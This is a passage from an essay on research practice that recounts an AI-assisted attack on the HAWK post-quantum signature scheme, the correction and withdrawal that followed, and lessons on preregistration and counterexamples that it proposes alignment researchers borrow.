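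The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen spent two days building a version of the attack with the help of AI models. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports 17 successes in 2,467 attempts on a toy version of HAWK with n = 8, where n measures the size of the scheme, and none in 51 attempts with n = 16. The paper proposing the attack had claimed that the wait for a success grows with the cube of n, so doubling n should make it about eight times longer. Instead, a number closely related to the wait grew about 360-fold, from 242 to 87,330. The versions of HAWK intended for real use have an n of 512 or 1,024.

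Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption. On 30 June, five days after posting the paper, Nelson and colleagues added a correction to its abstract. They explained which objects they had failed to count and accepted that the attack seemed much slower than they had claimed. They also noted that other people's experiments had confirmed the first three assumptions. Anyone who looks up the attack now sees the correction with the claim, which is rare for a flawed machine-learning paper.

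HAWK had other faults. In the same year, *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted a claim that the scheme had certain extra protections without modification. The official program for verifying signatures barely checked whether a public key was valid.

### The attack that worked

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found the missing symmetry. Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising them was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on organising the work. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second kept going and made it work, so even this search came close to a false rejection.

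*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives new estimates for the two full-sized versions. Anthropic's announcement gives those for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target for attackers.

| Version | Estimated work before | Estimated work after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
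| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 8 × 10³¹ times |

Nobody can carry out 2¹⁰⁸ operations, so the full-sized versions are still impractical to attack, but attacking HAWK-256 is now practical. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program should recover a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server. The program then signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with NIST's own software, so a sceptic can test the attack without following the mathematics.

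HAWK's team withdrew the scheme the next day. The team confirmed the attack and explained that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the key size, would make HAWK too inefficient to compete. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* still lists HAWK and notes that its team withdrew it. This record is much clearer than an entry in alignment's Graveyard, because anyone can find out who withdrew the scheme, when and why.

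HAWK's team acted quickly on a confirmed result, but the single day is a poor measure of how quickly cryptographers filter out weak ideas. Anthropic had sent the team the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks to check it. HAWK had been public for more than three and a half years, about as long as some of the slowest alignment proposals took to change.

The designers withdrew HAWK without giving up the promising idea behind it. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He says the team deliberately pushed for efficiency and "went one step too far". He wants to continue the research now that there is no pressure to produce a standard. Straznickas and Weis identify related number systems on which their attack does not work, which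 may give the designers a place to start.

A scheme that has survived years of public attack may still have a flaw that nobody has found. SIKE remained a candidate in an earlier NIST competition for years before researchers broke it completely in about an hour on a laptop. Checking a claimed attack can also take longer than finding it. Anthropic's model took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The full attack is too large to run, and two researchers needed almost a month to become confident it was correct.

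### What alignment researchers can borrow

Registration suits an experiment with a fixed question, such as Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, and it could have registered that prediction in advance, along with the data and the scoring method. Registration would also help readers interpret more complicated results. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, got quite different answers depending on how much of each text the competing methods could use. If they had registered one of these comparisons as the main one, readers wouldn't have to wonder whether the researchers chose it because of its result.

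A registered target can be useful even if the method changes. Redwood kept altering its tools and training data, so it could not have planned every step of its work on the injury classifier. But it could have stated at the start how reliable the classifier had to be. Redwood would then have had to report in its first blog post that the project had missed the target, and it might not have needed to correct the post later.

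Evidence from psychology suggests that recording plans will not reveal many failures unless someone also promises to publish the results. Reviewers have to assess the plan before that promise is made, which takes time. If they took four months, as NeurIPS did to review finished papers, a new generation of models might arrive before the experiment began. Preregistration alone can be very fast, as Chen and colleagues' AI researchers showed by describing each method before they tested it.

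Alignment researchers would also need a reason to comply. Medicine has laws and fines, yet many results still go unpublished. Scher's proposed database of alignment experiments would have had to rely on goodwill. Franco and colleagues suggest that funders could penalise researchers who never write up their results. An alignment funder could hold back the last part of a grant until the team posts a short account of what happened, whether or not the project worked.

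Counterexamples work well for testing precise claims. HAWK's designers specified what an attacker would have to do and how much work it should take, so everyone could agree when an attack had succeeded. The rules of ARC's contest on latent knowledge were similarly specific. The theorem about prover-estimator debate was also specific, so other researchers could find and repair its error.

Cryptographers also study deliberately weakened targets. HAWK-256 gave attackers a target they could break, and researchers routinely attack AES with only seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. A successful attack on the weaker version shows how much of the safety margin is left. Alignment researchers test their methods on weaker models for a similar reason, but nobody knows everything that will separate today's models from far more capable ones, whereas cryptographers know exactly what the other three rounds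 of AES do.

Neither approach works well for a loosely stated plan, such as handing alignment research over to AI step by step. The plan has no single outcome to register, and its supporters can answer most counterexamples by changing a detail. Critics can still test any part that is precise enough. For example, Bowkis and colleagues worry about shared mistakes. To test this, researchers could ask AI agents to write ten papers on a question whose answer is already known, and register in advance how they will count the errors the papers share. If the agents often made the same mistake, supporters would have to explain how they would catch it when nobody knows the answer.
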